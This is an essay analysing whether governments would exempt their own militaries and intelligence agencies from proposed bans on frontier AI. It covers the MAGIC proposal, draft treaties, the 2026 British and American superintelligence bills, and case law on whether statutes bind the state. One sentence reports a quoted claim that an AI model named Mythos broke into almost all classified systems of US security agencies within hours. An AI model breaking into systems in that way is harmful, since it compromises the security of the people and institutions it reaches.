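# Would governments exempt their own militaries from a ban on frontier AI development?

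## The ban, the monopoly and the ways a government can stay outside them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the training that produces them. Training, the computation in which a model learns from data, takes many thousands of specialised chips at the frontier, and few organisations can pay for it. Since 2023 several researchers and campaigners have proposed that governments ban frontier AI development by everyone except one international body. Each state would write the ban into its own law and enforce it on its own territory.

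Every state that could ban frontier AI development also has armed forces, and usually intelligence services, with their own reasons to want the best models. A ban on private frontier training could leave these agencies free to train models themselves, and even legislators who write "no one" may mean only companies. Self-exemption means that a state leaves its own agencies outside a prohibition it imposes on others, by whatever legal route. If every member of an international project did this, the project would still have competitors, and those competitors would be the least open to inspection.

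### One permitted developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) set out an early and unusually explicit version of the idea. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, but it roughly means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. MAGIC would have a development monopoly, meaning that it would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power, and its member states would impose a moratorium on everyone else.

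Hausenloy and colleagues argue for MAGIC on the grounds that auditing a finished model comes too late, because a model may gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. Somebody therefore has to watch the training and be able to abort it, which they think is only practical in one closely guarded facility. MAGIC would build systems slowly, stop when it could not show that the next step was safe, and share the benefits among its members.

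The ban would limit the total computing used to make a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer). Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Member states would order cloud-computing companies, which rent out chips, to block any larger run, and would check one another's enforcement. Later they would also track advanced chips and restrict exports to states that stayed out or broke the rules. The limit would have to fall over time, since better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

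The paper says almost nothing about governments' own programmes. Hausenloy and colleagues would make "any advanced AI development outside of MAGIC illegal", and "any" is broad enough to include a defence ministry. But their first means of enforcement is through cloud companies, because almost all AI companies use one, and this would miss an intelligence agency with its own data centre. The paper mentions the military mainly as a model of secrecy. The US armed forces hid the nature of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Hausenloy and colleagues treat this as evidence that MAGIC could keep its secrets, but it is equally good evidence that a member state could keep a programme secret from MAGIC.

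They say openly that they leave aside political feasibility and the legislation a ban would need. This omission is unfortunate because the legislation is where a government would exempt itself.

Miotti, one of the MAGIC proposal's three authors, later filled part of the gap. His *Taking control* (2023) proposed a moratorium under which "no one" except MAGIC may develop AI above a threshold, again 10^24 FLOP, which he put at around the size of ChatGPT. Article II of his companion text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), requires each state to prohibit the "civilian or military" development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above the threshold. So at least one of the three meant the ban to cover armies.

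*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments have reason to agree to this because no country has an interest in any actor, "including itself", building a technology that could overpower every government's security forces. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument is good if Miotti is right that nobody could control such a system. A defence ministry that expected to control it would reach the opposite conclusion, and could find support in the same essay. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as confirming that Anthropic's model Mythos broke into almost all of their classified systems within hours. Some officials will read that as grounds for a ban, and others as a reason to make sure their own side has the model first. Much of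 the disagreement about self-exemption probably comes down to which of these views the officials involved hold.

Later designs for the monopoly give members more freedom. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project led by the United States and eight allied or chip-producing countries, with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Members could still train models above that threshold if the project approved and they accepted oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and approving a member's own training run is not on the list of major decisions that need two thirds. On a literal reading, the United States could use its own votes to approve a training run by its Defense Department,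 subject to that oversight. The paper calls its specifics "almost certainly off-base", so this one gap should not be given much weight, but it shows that an exemption can come from inside the monopoly as well as from national law.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes an even narrower monopoly, covering only training runs that are both very large and aimed at particular dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, designing chips or engineering pathogens. An army could then train a huge model for logistics, for example, and stay within the rules. But a general model good enough for demanding staff work would quite likely be good at AI research too, whatever its stated aim.

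Some international projects don't raise the problem of exemptions because they don't ask any country to stop developing AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes that middle-sized powers pool their chips and researchers to catch up with the United States and China.

### What a treaty binds and what a statute binds

A treaty is a promise between states. If an army breaks it, the army's state is in breach, and other states can protest or retaliate. Sending violators to prison normally requires a domestic statute, which usually applies to individuals and companies.

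The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows the two layers. Article I forbids the member states themselves to develop, produce, keep or use chemical weapons. Article VII obliges each state to legislate against "natural and legal persons", meaning people and bodies such as companies. *National implementing legislation*, a checklist for legislators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, is also about laws that bind such persons. The United States needs the second layer because the convention is not self-executing in American law, so a prosecutor needs an act of Congress, as Opinio Juris' *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States* (2013) explains. Congress passed one in 1998. It is now the U.S. Code's chapter *Chemical Weapons*, which makes it a crime for "any person" to knowingly develop, produce, possess or use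 such a weapon.

If a state implemented a treaty ban with a law that covered only persons and companies, any chemist who broke the law could be prosecuted, but the army as an institution would not be bound by it. Only foreign governments could hold the army to account, and if the state left the treaty, no one could.

The expected order of events makes this worse for frontier AI. Miotti and Hausenloy and colleagues both expect national bans to come first, in the United States or Britain, and the treaty to grow out of them. Until then there would be only domestic bans, which tend not to cover the state itself. Miotti suggests that the first national cap could be an order from the executive branch, which can generally write exceptions into its own orders.

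Legislators have closed this gap when they wanted to. The American chemical weapons statute exempts federal agencies only for holding, receiving or handing over a weapon "pending destruction", not for developing or producing one. The Parliament of Canada's equivalent, *An Act to implement the Convention on the Prohibition of… Chemical Weapons*, has a section headed "Binding on Her Majesty". Section 37 of the UK Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* binds the Crown, which in British law means the government. The Crown cannot be criminally liable under the act, but a court may declare its conduct unlawful if someone with an interest applies, and individual public servants are liable like anybody else.

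That is a real constraint, but a weak one against a secret programme, because people can't go to court over a laboratory they don't know exists.

A statute can also turn out narrower than the treaty it implements, even where the wording is close. In *Bond v. United States* (2014) the US Supreme Court considered the prosecution of a woman who had used toxic chemicals in a private quarrel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), the court ruled that Congress had not intended the chemical weapons statute to reach her conduct, which lay in an area that belongs primarily to the states. The scholar Jean Galbraith has pointed out that such a ruling can create a gap between treaty and statute. The legal commentary *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* replies that the ruling did not put the United States in breach, since under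 the convention it does not matter which level of government does the enforcing. An American court might read a general ban on frontier training just as cautiously where it touched military command, though the analogy is fairly loose because Bond was about federalism.

### Four routes to self-exemption

A government that wants to keep its own frontier programme has four main ways to do it.

1. The statute is silent about the government. Under the British rule of Crown immunity, a statute binds the government only if it says so or necessarily implies it, so a ban on frontier training by "any person", without a clause like section 37, would probably leave Britain's signals-intelligence agency free to train. (The British and American bills of 2026 to ban superintelligence have to be read with this in mind.)

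2. The statute has an exclusion clause, a provision saying that it does not apply to military, defence or national-security activity. The European Union's AI Act has one.

3. The treaty or statute has a protective-purpose clause, which permits otherwise forbidden work when it serves defence against the forbidden weapon. The UK Parliament's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* makes an exception of this kind for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

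4. The state accepts the duty in full but shields its sites from inspection. In Miotti's draft treaty Article II covers military development, while Article V leaves visits by independent evaluators to a protocol that the parties have still to negotiate.

These ways of staying outside a ban differ most in how visible they are. An exclusion clause is public, so other governments can object to it or copy it. Silence is easier to miss because no legislator has to vote for an exemption. A protective-purpose clause shifts the argument to intent, which is a poor guide with AI because a model trained to find weaknesses in a country's own networks can also find them in anyone else's.

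Unlike an exemption, shielding a site from inspection leaves the ban intact on paper. A state that trains behind the shield is breaking the ban, but other states lack evidence of it. Even the best drafting cannot solve this problem. The draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to postpone superintelligence, has an article that binds the signatories themselves. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that article follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons. Under this agreement too, it remains an open question what inspectors may see in a military data centre.

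### Contractors

Most militaries would buy a frontier model rather than train one. Argüello (2026), in a policy brief for the NPSGlobal Foundation, writes that the urgent challenge in military AI for most states will be buying, licensing and operating systems, because they will not develop advanced ones themselves. One reason is cost, since Abecassis and colleagues give projections in which the leading training run rises from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They doubt that any single middle-sized power could sustain a frontier programme on domestic computing without something like a war economy. They estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

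Self-exemption is mainly a question about the United States and China, because most other governments could not afford to train a frontier model even if they were allowed to. Even a rich state would gain little from an exemption that covered only "the armed forces" if the ban still applied to its suppliers, because they would soon have nothing new to sell. The government would then have to extend the exemption to firms or bring the work into its own laboratories.

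A military exemption could easily be worded to cover firms. The American chemical weapons statute lets any person authorised by law or by "an appropriate officer of the United States" hold a weapon until it is destroyed. Similar wording in a ban on frontier training, without the restriction to weapons awaiting destruction, would let an official license a company's entire programme, so the ban would fall mostly on companies without a defence contract. The licensed company would keep its staff and data centres, and it would own or at least have handled a model far ahead of anything its unlicensed rivals could lawfully make. It is hard to believe that none of this would reach its commercial products.

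State laboratories would separate public from private development more clearly. They would be slow to build and would need researchers who now work for the companies, though a ban would free up many of those researchers and a great many chips. A government in a hurry could take over existing laboratories instead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single American project under direct government control, and suggests that the Defense Production Act might make it possible. The act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control how scarce materials and services are distributed. Using it this way could amount to a ban on frontier training outside the government's project, in which case the same measure would ban private training and exempt the government.

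The international body might depend on the same companies that supply national militaries. Forethought's project would contract out its development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A firm could then train models for both the monopoly and its home government's defence ministry, with engineers who could work on either. An inspector who found a very large training run there would have to establish whom it was for before deciding whether it was legal.

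## The British and American bills of 2026 to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, about two weeks apart, legislators in London and Washington proposed bills to ban superintelligence. Each bill would ban it for everyone at home and direct the government to seek an international ban. Neither would create a development monopoly, but they are the closest thing yet to the national bans that a project like MAGIC would need, so it matters whether they would apply to armies and intelligence agencies. The British bill expressly binds the government, although its enforcement powers may not. The American sponsors promise that "no person or entity" may build superintelligence, but American courts and presidents have disagreed about whether words like these cover the government.

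### What the British bill forbids

ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented it on 8 September as a private member's bill, meaning it came from an individual member, not the government.

Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an AI system counts as superintelligence if it could seriously damage British national security because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill has no FLOP threshold.

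It would be hard to prove in court that a half-trained model was on its way to meeting this definition, so the draft also covers "precursors". Precursor resources are inputs such as computing capacity, whose suppliers would have to keep records of their customers. Precursor skills are abilities that suggest superintelligence is getting close: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, all without meaningful human direction. Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build, and the draft names one, automating AI research.

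Under clause 7, a person commits an offence by intentionally working to develop superintelligence or to help others develop it, or by recklessly disregarding the risk of doing so. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as helping. If someone's work has led to such an improvement, even as a side effect, clause 8 presumes that there was a substantial risk. Deploying or operating a superintelligence is an offence under clause 9, as is automating AI research under clause 14. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the forfeiture of the models, data and hardware involved.

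For an intelligence agency, the rules on precursor skills matter more than the ban on superintelligence. Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, breaks into foreign networks, and a model that could do this unaided is probably one of the first things it would want. Clause 7 would make it an offence to set out to make a model materially better at this. A protective purpose would not excuse the work, because it is no defence to a charge of intentional development that the work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind" or was an adjunct to other research.

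A government lawyer could argue that the draft's description of the hacking skill, gaining "unauthorised access", excludes GCHQ's hacking because GCHQ acts under warrants. But the definition covers what a system can do, and a model that can enter a network with a warrant can also enter it without one. Requiring an officer to approve each step would not help much, because a skill counts if the system could exercise it with only nominal human involvement, whether or not it ever does.

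A reluctant government would have two other, more promising ways around the ban. First, the definitions of precursor skills and accelerants take effect only once the Home Secretary has specified them in regulations. The Home Secretary "must" do this, but the draft sets no deadline, and until it happens only the core offences have any effect. Second, activities carried out wholly abroad are not an offence. GCHQ could not rely on this just by renting an American data centre, since activities count as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in Britain. But the Americans could build a model and share it. GCHQ could use it freely as long as it fell short of superintelligence, because the offences concerning precursor skills cover improving them, not using them.

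The Home Secretary would enforce the act, or could delegate the job to another public authority. Inspectors could enter any premises except private homes, examine equipment and data, and test AI systems without their owners watching. The draft calls these visits "challenge inspections", a term from arms control, where another treaty party requests the inspection. Here the state's own minister would order it. The Home Secretary could also suspend activities that seemed to break the law, and could issue emergency directions, renewable every six months, even to people who had broken no rule.

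### Where the British bill binds the Crown

Clauses 11 and 16, which end the parts on superintelligence and precursors respectively, both read "This Part binds the Crown." No clause exempts defence or the intelligence services. The draft treats them as possible victims of a superintelligence and as bodies that would have to respond to one. This is consistent with Sobel's statement to Parliament, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, that superintelligence would "not be a tool that we can leverage".

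The British bill expressly applies its ban to the government. A ban on "any person" might have exempted the government by not mentioning it, a problem ControlAI evidently saw. But Part 4 of the draft, which contains the penalties, inspections and suspension notices, has no sentence applying it to the government. The ban may therefore apply to GCHQ without the Home Secretary having the power to send an inspector there.

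The best guide to how a British court would answer is *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), a case about smoking in prison. The Health Act 2006 had banned smoking in enclosed public places and workplaces. Paul Black, a non-smoker held at Wymott prison, complained about smoking in its common areas and wanted prisoners to have free and confidential access to the telephone line on which the public could report breaches. The justice secretary refused, arguing that the ban did not bind the Crown and so did not apply in state prisons. Black won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal and, unanimously, in the Supreme Court.

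Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, kept the rule of Crown immunity, partly because Parliament had passed many acts on the understanding that this was the law. Where an act does not mention the Crown, a court asks whether its words, read in the light of their context and purpose, necessarily imply that the Crown is bound. It is not enough that the act is for the public good, or that it would do more good if it bound the Crown. But a claimant doesn't have to show that the act would be useless unless it bound the Crown, though some readings of earlier cases had suggested that they did.

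The smoking ban did not pass this test. The part of the same act on controlled drugs had a clause binding the Crown, so the drafters knew how to write one. The act did list prisons among the places that ministers could exempt, which seemed to imply that the ban otherwise covered them. But private companies run some British prisons, and the mention of prisons made sense even if it meant only those.

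Both points count against reading Part 4 of the superintelligence bill as binding the Crown. The bill includes the sentence twice elsewhere but omits it from Part 4, so a court could infer that the omission was deliberate. Clause 25 requires inspectors to take care with information whose disclosure would harm national security. Defence companies also hold such information, and the clause makes sense if it is only about them, so it does not necessarily imply that inspectors were expected inside GCHQ. The mention of prisons in Black could be explained in a similar way.

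The case for applying the penalties to the Crown is probably stronger than the case for applying the inspection powers. If the penalties did not apply to people working for the Crown, the offences in Part 2 would have no consequences for those people, and clause 11 would be nearly pointless. A court could reasonably hold that, by necessary implication, a GCHQ engineer who commits the offence faces the sentence. Clause 11 would still have some effect without the inspection powers, so a court would have less reason to imply those.

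The gap may well be an accident. The draft has several incorrect cross-references. Clause 20, for example, sets the penalty for an offence under "section 13(7)", but the offence is in 13(9). The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quotes also differs slightly from ControlAI's draft, so the wording was not entirely settled. If Parliament ever debated the bill seriously, somebody would probably notice Part 4, and the Ministry of Defence would then have to say whether it wanted the gap closed.

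If the bill had said nothing about the Crown, its purpose would make a better argument than Black had for binding the Crown by implication. The Health Act could achieve most of its aim without the Crown, because smoking in a prison doesn't stop a restaurant from being smoke-free. Clause 1 of the superintelligence bill gives its purpose as the "effective prevention" of superintelligence within the United Kingdom, and a single government laboratory could defeat that. The Crown's lawyers would reply that ministers already control their own laboratories and don't need an act of Parliament to restrain them. Judges tend to be cautious about defence, and the court in Black wanted more than a good reason for binding the Crown. The government would probably still have the better chance of winning, so ControlAI was right not to rely on implication.

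The British government has refused to support the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel presented the bill that ministers did not consider it the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against national-security risks. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course a week later, and that the government again refused. Private members' bills seldom pass without government support, and *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (MLex, 2026) notes that members often propose them to raise awareness.

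Given the refusal, the strong Crown clauses are weak evidence of what a British government would accept. Campaigners wrote the clauses, and the departments that would be bound by them have not had to negotiate over them. A government bill would go through those departments first. If that bill were narrower and justified by national security, the agencies responsible for it would be well placed to ask for an exemption.

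### What the American sponsors have promised

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. They introduced it on 23 September and published the full text with a section-by-section summary.

In their first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar say that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligence. Their first definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their second covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The first definition seems to have narrowed before the bill was introduced, since *Sanders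 superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the MAGIC threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, according to Stan. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that firms would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The bill would ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions.

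Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Entities would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

The sponsors' summary neither exempts the armed forces and intelligence agencies nor explicitly binds them, and news reports of the bill don't address the question. The full text could settle it by defining "person", as the Atomic Energy Act did by including every government agency except the one in charge of atomic energy. The case law matters only if the bill leaves the word undefined.

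The other evidence about what the sponsors intended is mixed. The phrase "no person or entity" is very broad. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders wants to ban systems that humanity cannot fully control "at home and around the world", which leaves no obvious room for an American military system. But the announcement is aimed at "AI oligarchs", and all its examples of AI escaping control come from companies. The charter requirement is also for companies. From the announcement alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the sponsors had not thought much about the Pentagon.

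### Whether an agency is a "person" in American law

American courts presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the government, which favours the government when a law restricts what persons may do. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), a company with a patent on a method of handling undeliverable post sued the government over the Postal Service's use of a similar one. The Postal Service asked the Patent Office to review the patent, under a law that lets "a person" request such reviews, and the Patent Office cancelled the relevant claims. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Postal Service was not a "person" under that law and so had no right to request the review.

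Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion relied on a long-standing presumption that "person" does not include the sovereign. The presumption follows ordinary usage and the Dictionary Act, a federal statute that defines common words for all other statutes. Its definition of "person" covers individuals, corporations, partnerships and similar bodies, but omits governments. Congress can include the government, but a court needs some affirmative sign in the law's text or context that Congress meant to do so.

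Under the presumption that "person" excludes the government, the word would not cover the Defense Department in the Sanders-Casar bill. "Entity" might cover it, because people call government bodies entities and the presumption is about "person". But courts interpret words in light of the words around them, and the bill's penalty for entities, dissolution, fits only a corporation, since no judge can dissolve the Defense Department.

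*Nardone v. United States* (1937) reached the opposite result. Federal agents had tapped alcohol smugglers' telephone calls and described the calls at their trial. The Communications Act of 1934 provided that "no person" could intercept a communication and divulge its contents without the sender's authority. The government argued that Congress could not have meant to include federal agents catching criminals, but the Supreme Court disagreed and overturned the convictions.

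Justice Roberts accepted that general words in a statute sometimes leave out the government, either because applying the law to the government would take away one of its established rights or interests, or because the result would be absurd, as when a speed limit is applied to a policeman chasing a criminal. Wiretapping fit neither exception, and Roberts relied instead on a principle that general words do cover the government when a statute is meant to prevent injury and wrong. He thought Congress might have preferred to let some criminals go free rather than have officers use methods that destroy personal liberty.

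A ban on superintelligence looks much more like the wiretapping law than the patent law in Return Mail, because it forbids something harmful rather than giving people a right to use a procedure. If the bills' sponsors are right about the harm, it does not depend on who builds the system.

The cases also differ in that Return Mail was about an agency as an institution, whereas Nardone was about the people who work for one. The National Security Agency can't train a model without its engineers, each of whom is a person even if the agency itself is not. If a court followed Nardone, a ban on any "person" could reach a secret government programme through its staff. It would also reach contractors, including the private companies that operate the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories for the Energy Department. Contractors matter especially for nuclear weapons, because a model that helps to design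 such weapons has one of the bill's forbidden characteristics.

The government's best reply would rely on the exceptions in *Nardone* itself. Its lawyers would say that arming the country is as well established a prerogative as any, and that it would be absurd to stop the Pentagon from preparing against weapons that China might build. They could also cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a security-clearance case in which the Supreme Court observed that courts are reluctant to intrude on military and national-security affairs unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise, and argue that the general phrase "no person or entity" does not do so.

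The absurdity argument again depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. By passing the bill, Congress would presumably have decided that nobody could, and a judge ought to respect that decision. This makes the prohibition a better candidate for the Nardone reading than its wording alone suggests. The argument is weaker for the 10^25 pause, because systems above that threshold may be controllable, and ordinary commercial models have exceeded it for several years.

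If an American ban on superintelligence did not say whether it applied to the government, a court would probably find that it covered government employees and contractors, though without much confidence, and that it did not cover the agencies themselves. In Britain, where the presumption is stricter, the same silence would more likely protect everyone involved, because Crown servants can often share the Crown's immunity for what they do on duty. In *Cooper v Hawkins* (1904), for example, the driver of a Crown steam engine escaped liability for speeding because the speed limit did not bind the Crown. The decision resembles the American courts' example of an absurd result, except that no chase justified the speeding.

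### Roosevelt's exception for national defence

The Supreme Court's rulings against federal wiretapping did not end it for long. In 1939, in a second Nardone case, the court ruled against the government again and also excluded evidence that agents had found through the taps. In March 1940 Attorney General Robert Jackson ordered the Justice Department to stop wiretapping.

On 21 May 1940, with German armies advancing through France, President Franklin Roosevelt sent Jackson a confidential memorandum. He wrote that he agreed with the broad purpose of the court's decision, but was convinced that the court had never meant it to apply to "grave matters involving the defense of the nation". He authorised Jackson to approve listening devices, case by case, against people suspected of subversive activities, including suspected spies. He told Jackson to keep such cases to a minimum and to limit them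 as far as possible to aliens.

The president inferred an exception for defence, although Congress had not changed the statute's wording, "no person", and the Supreme Court had not mentioned such an exception. The Justice Department supported him with an argument from the statute's grammar. The act forbade a person to intercept a message *and* divulge it, so the department held that an agent who tapped a telephone and reported only to colleagues had not divulged anything, because the executive branch was a single body.

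The exception grew in 1946, when Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Truman to renew Roosevelt's authorisation. Clark quoted it but left out the sentence about keeping taps to a minimum and limiting them to aliens. He also asked to add cases involving domestic security or danger to human life, and Truman agreed. Congress did not legislate comprehensively on wiretapping until 1968, and did not require court orders for most taps on foreign spies inside the United States until 1978.

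During those decades, the courts still made it hard for prosecutors to use wiretaps at trial. In 1950 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee accused of spying for the Soviet Union, partly because of wiretaps. But this protection worked only when the government needed a judge to accept its evidence. An agency with an illegal AI model would never need to show it to a judge. It could train and use the model in secret for years, and the legal question might never come up.

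In 2010 the executive branch also exempted the government from a statute by interpretation. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, considered a law that forbids Americans to kill other Americans abroad. Although the law had no stated exception for the government, the office concluded that it did not prohibit a planned strike on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda leader in Yemen, because laws against killing implicitly allow killings under public authority. That reading is more plausible than Roosevelt's, since hardly anyone thinks ordinary murder laws apply to soldiers in battle. But an opinion on frontier AI could follow the same pattern and, like this one, stay secret for years.

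Such an opinion about the Sanders-Casar bill is fairly easy to imagine. It would begin with Return Mail, treat Nardone as a case about privacy, and conclude that Congress could not have meant to disarm the United States while China remained free to build superintelligence. A president who wanted that conclusion would not have to press the lawyers very hard. In the week the bill was introduced, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call.

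### The sentence that would settle it

Small amendments could close most of these gaps in both bills. In the British bill, "This Act binds the Crown" could replace clauses 11 and 16, and would also cover the enforcement powers. It would be sensible to let a court declare the Crown's conduct unlawful, as the Chemical Weapons Act does, in case judges decided that the Crown could not be prosecuted.

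The American bill needs a longer sentence because it must address the president as well as the courts. It could read, "'Person' includes every department and agency of the United States, including the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and no officer may authorise an exception." The first half would overcome the presumption in Return Mail and meet the requirement for specific language in Egan. The second half would rule out an authorisation like Roosevelt's, or at least make one much harder to write.

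A president could still claim that the sentence was unconstitutional. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office, by name, from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China. The office held some meetings anyway, after the Justice Department advised that the ban unconstitutionally restricted the president's power over diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the science office had broken the law, but nobody was prosecuted. The sums were tiny, and Congress's constitutional power over armies and weapons is much stronger than its power over diplomatic meetings. But a president who thought superintelligence would be decisive in war would have a far greater motive to make such a claim than anyone had in 2011.

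The best reason to include the sentence is therefore political. The defence committees and the agencies would have to object in public before the vote, and legislators would learn whether a ban that included the military had enough support. It is quite possible that it would not, and that the bill would lose its majority because of the sentence. A sponsor who wanted to apply the ban to companies first could reasonably leave the sentence out, but the resulting law would differ from the one that "no person or entity" seems to describe.

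### Who would prosecute an agency

If GCHQ trained a forbidden model after the British bill became law in its present form, the Home Secretary would be in charge of enforcement. The Home Secretary also oversees MI5, the domestic security service, and sits in cabinet with the Foreign Secretary, who oversees GCHQ. Colleagues in the same government would normally settle such a matter in private. If the Home Secretary did act, a fine would only move money from one public account to another, and the alternative maximum of 10% of turnover would be meaningless for GCHQ, which has no turnover.

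Parliament has made government departments prosecutable before. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 explicitly removes Crown bodies' immunity from prosecution under it, and lists the Ministry of Defence among the departments it covers, although it excludes military operations. The superintelligence bill is less explicit. Its clause "This Part binds the Crown" might expose a department to prosecution, but it would be unusual for a court to interpret it that broadly. The threat to individual officials is probably more serious.

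An outsider could in theory start a private prosecution in England, because the bill does not require official consent. But the Director of Public Prosecutions could take the case over and drop it, and the attorney general, a member of the government, could stop it. Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully, is more realistic. A group like ControlAI might well have standing to bring a case, but its evidence would most likely have to come from inside the agency.

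The draft's protection for whistleblowers looks weak for secret state programmes. Clause 24 would require secure reporting channels, immunity for those who report in good faith, and the protections of the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. But British employment law excludes the staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ from the 1998 Act's protections, and Clause 24 is in Part 4, which does not expressly bind the Crown. The people most likely to know about a secret state programme would therefore have the least certain protection, unless the regulations setting up the scheme specifically covered them.

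In the United States the Justice Department controls federal prosecutions, and private citizens cannot bring their own. The department would not charge another agency, and it would be unlikely to charge an engineer who had followed the department's legal advice. A later administration might take a different view of the programme, but the engineer could argue that they had relied on the earlier advice, and the outgoing president could have pardoned everyone involved. The president would have even more protection, because in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts.

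Secrecy would also hinder civil suits. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not challenge an American surveillance programme because they could not show that it was certain to intercept their communications. Someone who feared a secret military superintelligence would have even more trouble showing a personal injury before it was too late for a lawsuit to help.

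Congress has more ways to enforce a ban. It could forbid any spending on training above the threshold, and its intelligence committees can ask about classified programmes in closed session. Frontier training is also so expensive that it would be difficult to hide in a budget, unlike wiretapping. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence might help if the bill gave its inspectors security clearances and a right to enter military sites, but the president could dismiss its head, a cabinet member, for using those powers.

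## Military exclusions in the AI laws of Europe and South Korea

The British superintelligence bill would bind the government, and the sponsors' summary of the American bill leaves open whether it would too. But AI laws that have been passed usually exclude the military. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the Council of Europe's AI convention of the same year and South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, all have exclusion clauses for defence and national security. According to the Atlantic Council's *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (2025), the most wide-ranging and robust civil AI laws have specific carve-outs for the military.

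Unlike the campaigners' clauses in the British bill, these military exclusions survived negotiations in which defence ministries and intelligence services had a say. But all three instruments regulate how people sell and use AI and do not ban developing it, so they are an imperfect guide to what governments would do with a ban on frontier training.

### The three sentences of Article 2(3)

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing, with separate requirements for companies that sell general-purpose models. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions (SpringLex, *Article 3 Definitions*). A general-purpose model is the trained component inside such a system, and the same model can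 be used in many systems. Frontier training produces models, so it matters whether a clause refers to systems or models.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act in full. Under the first of the provision's three sentences, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not in any event affect member states' competences concerning national security. Much of this only restates the EU treaties, but the sentence adds that it applies whatever type of entity a state entrusts with national-security tasks, so the protection also covers private companies doing such work.

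The second sentence excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells them, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion also applies regardless of the type of entity, so it covers a contractor building a targeting system as well as the army that ordered it. The words "where and in so far" tie the exclusion to the activity instead of the product, so the Act can apply to a program used in a hospital even if the same program is excluded when used in a brigade headquarters.

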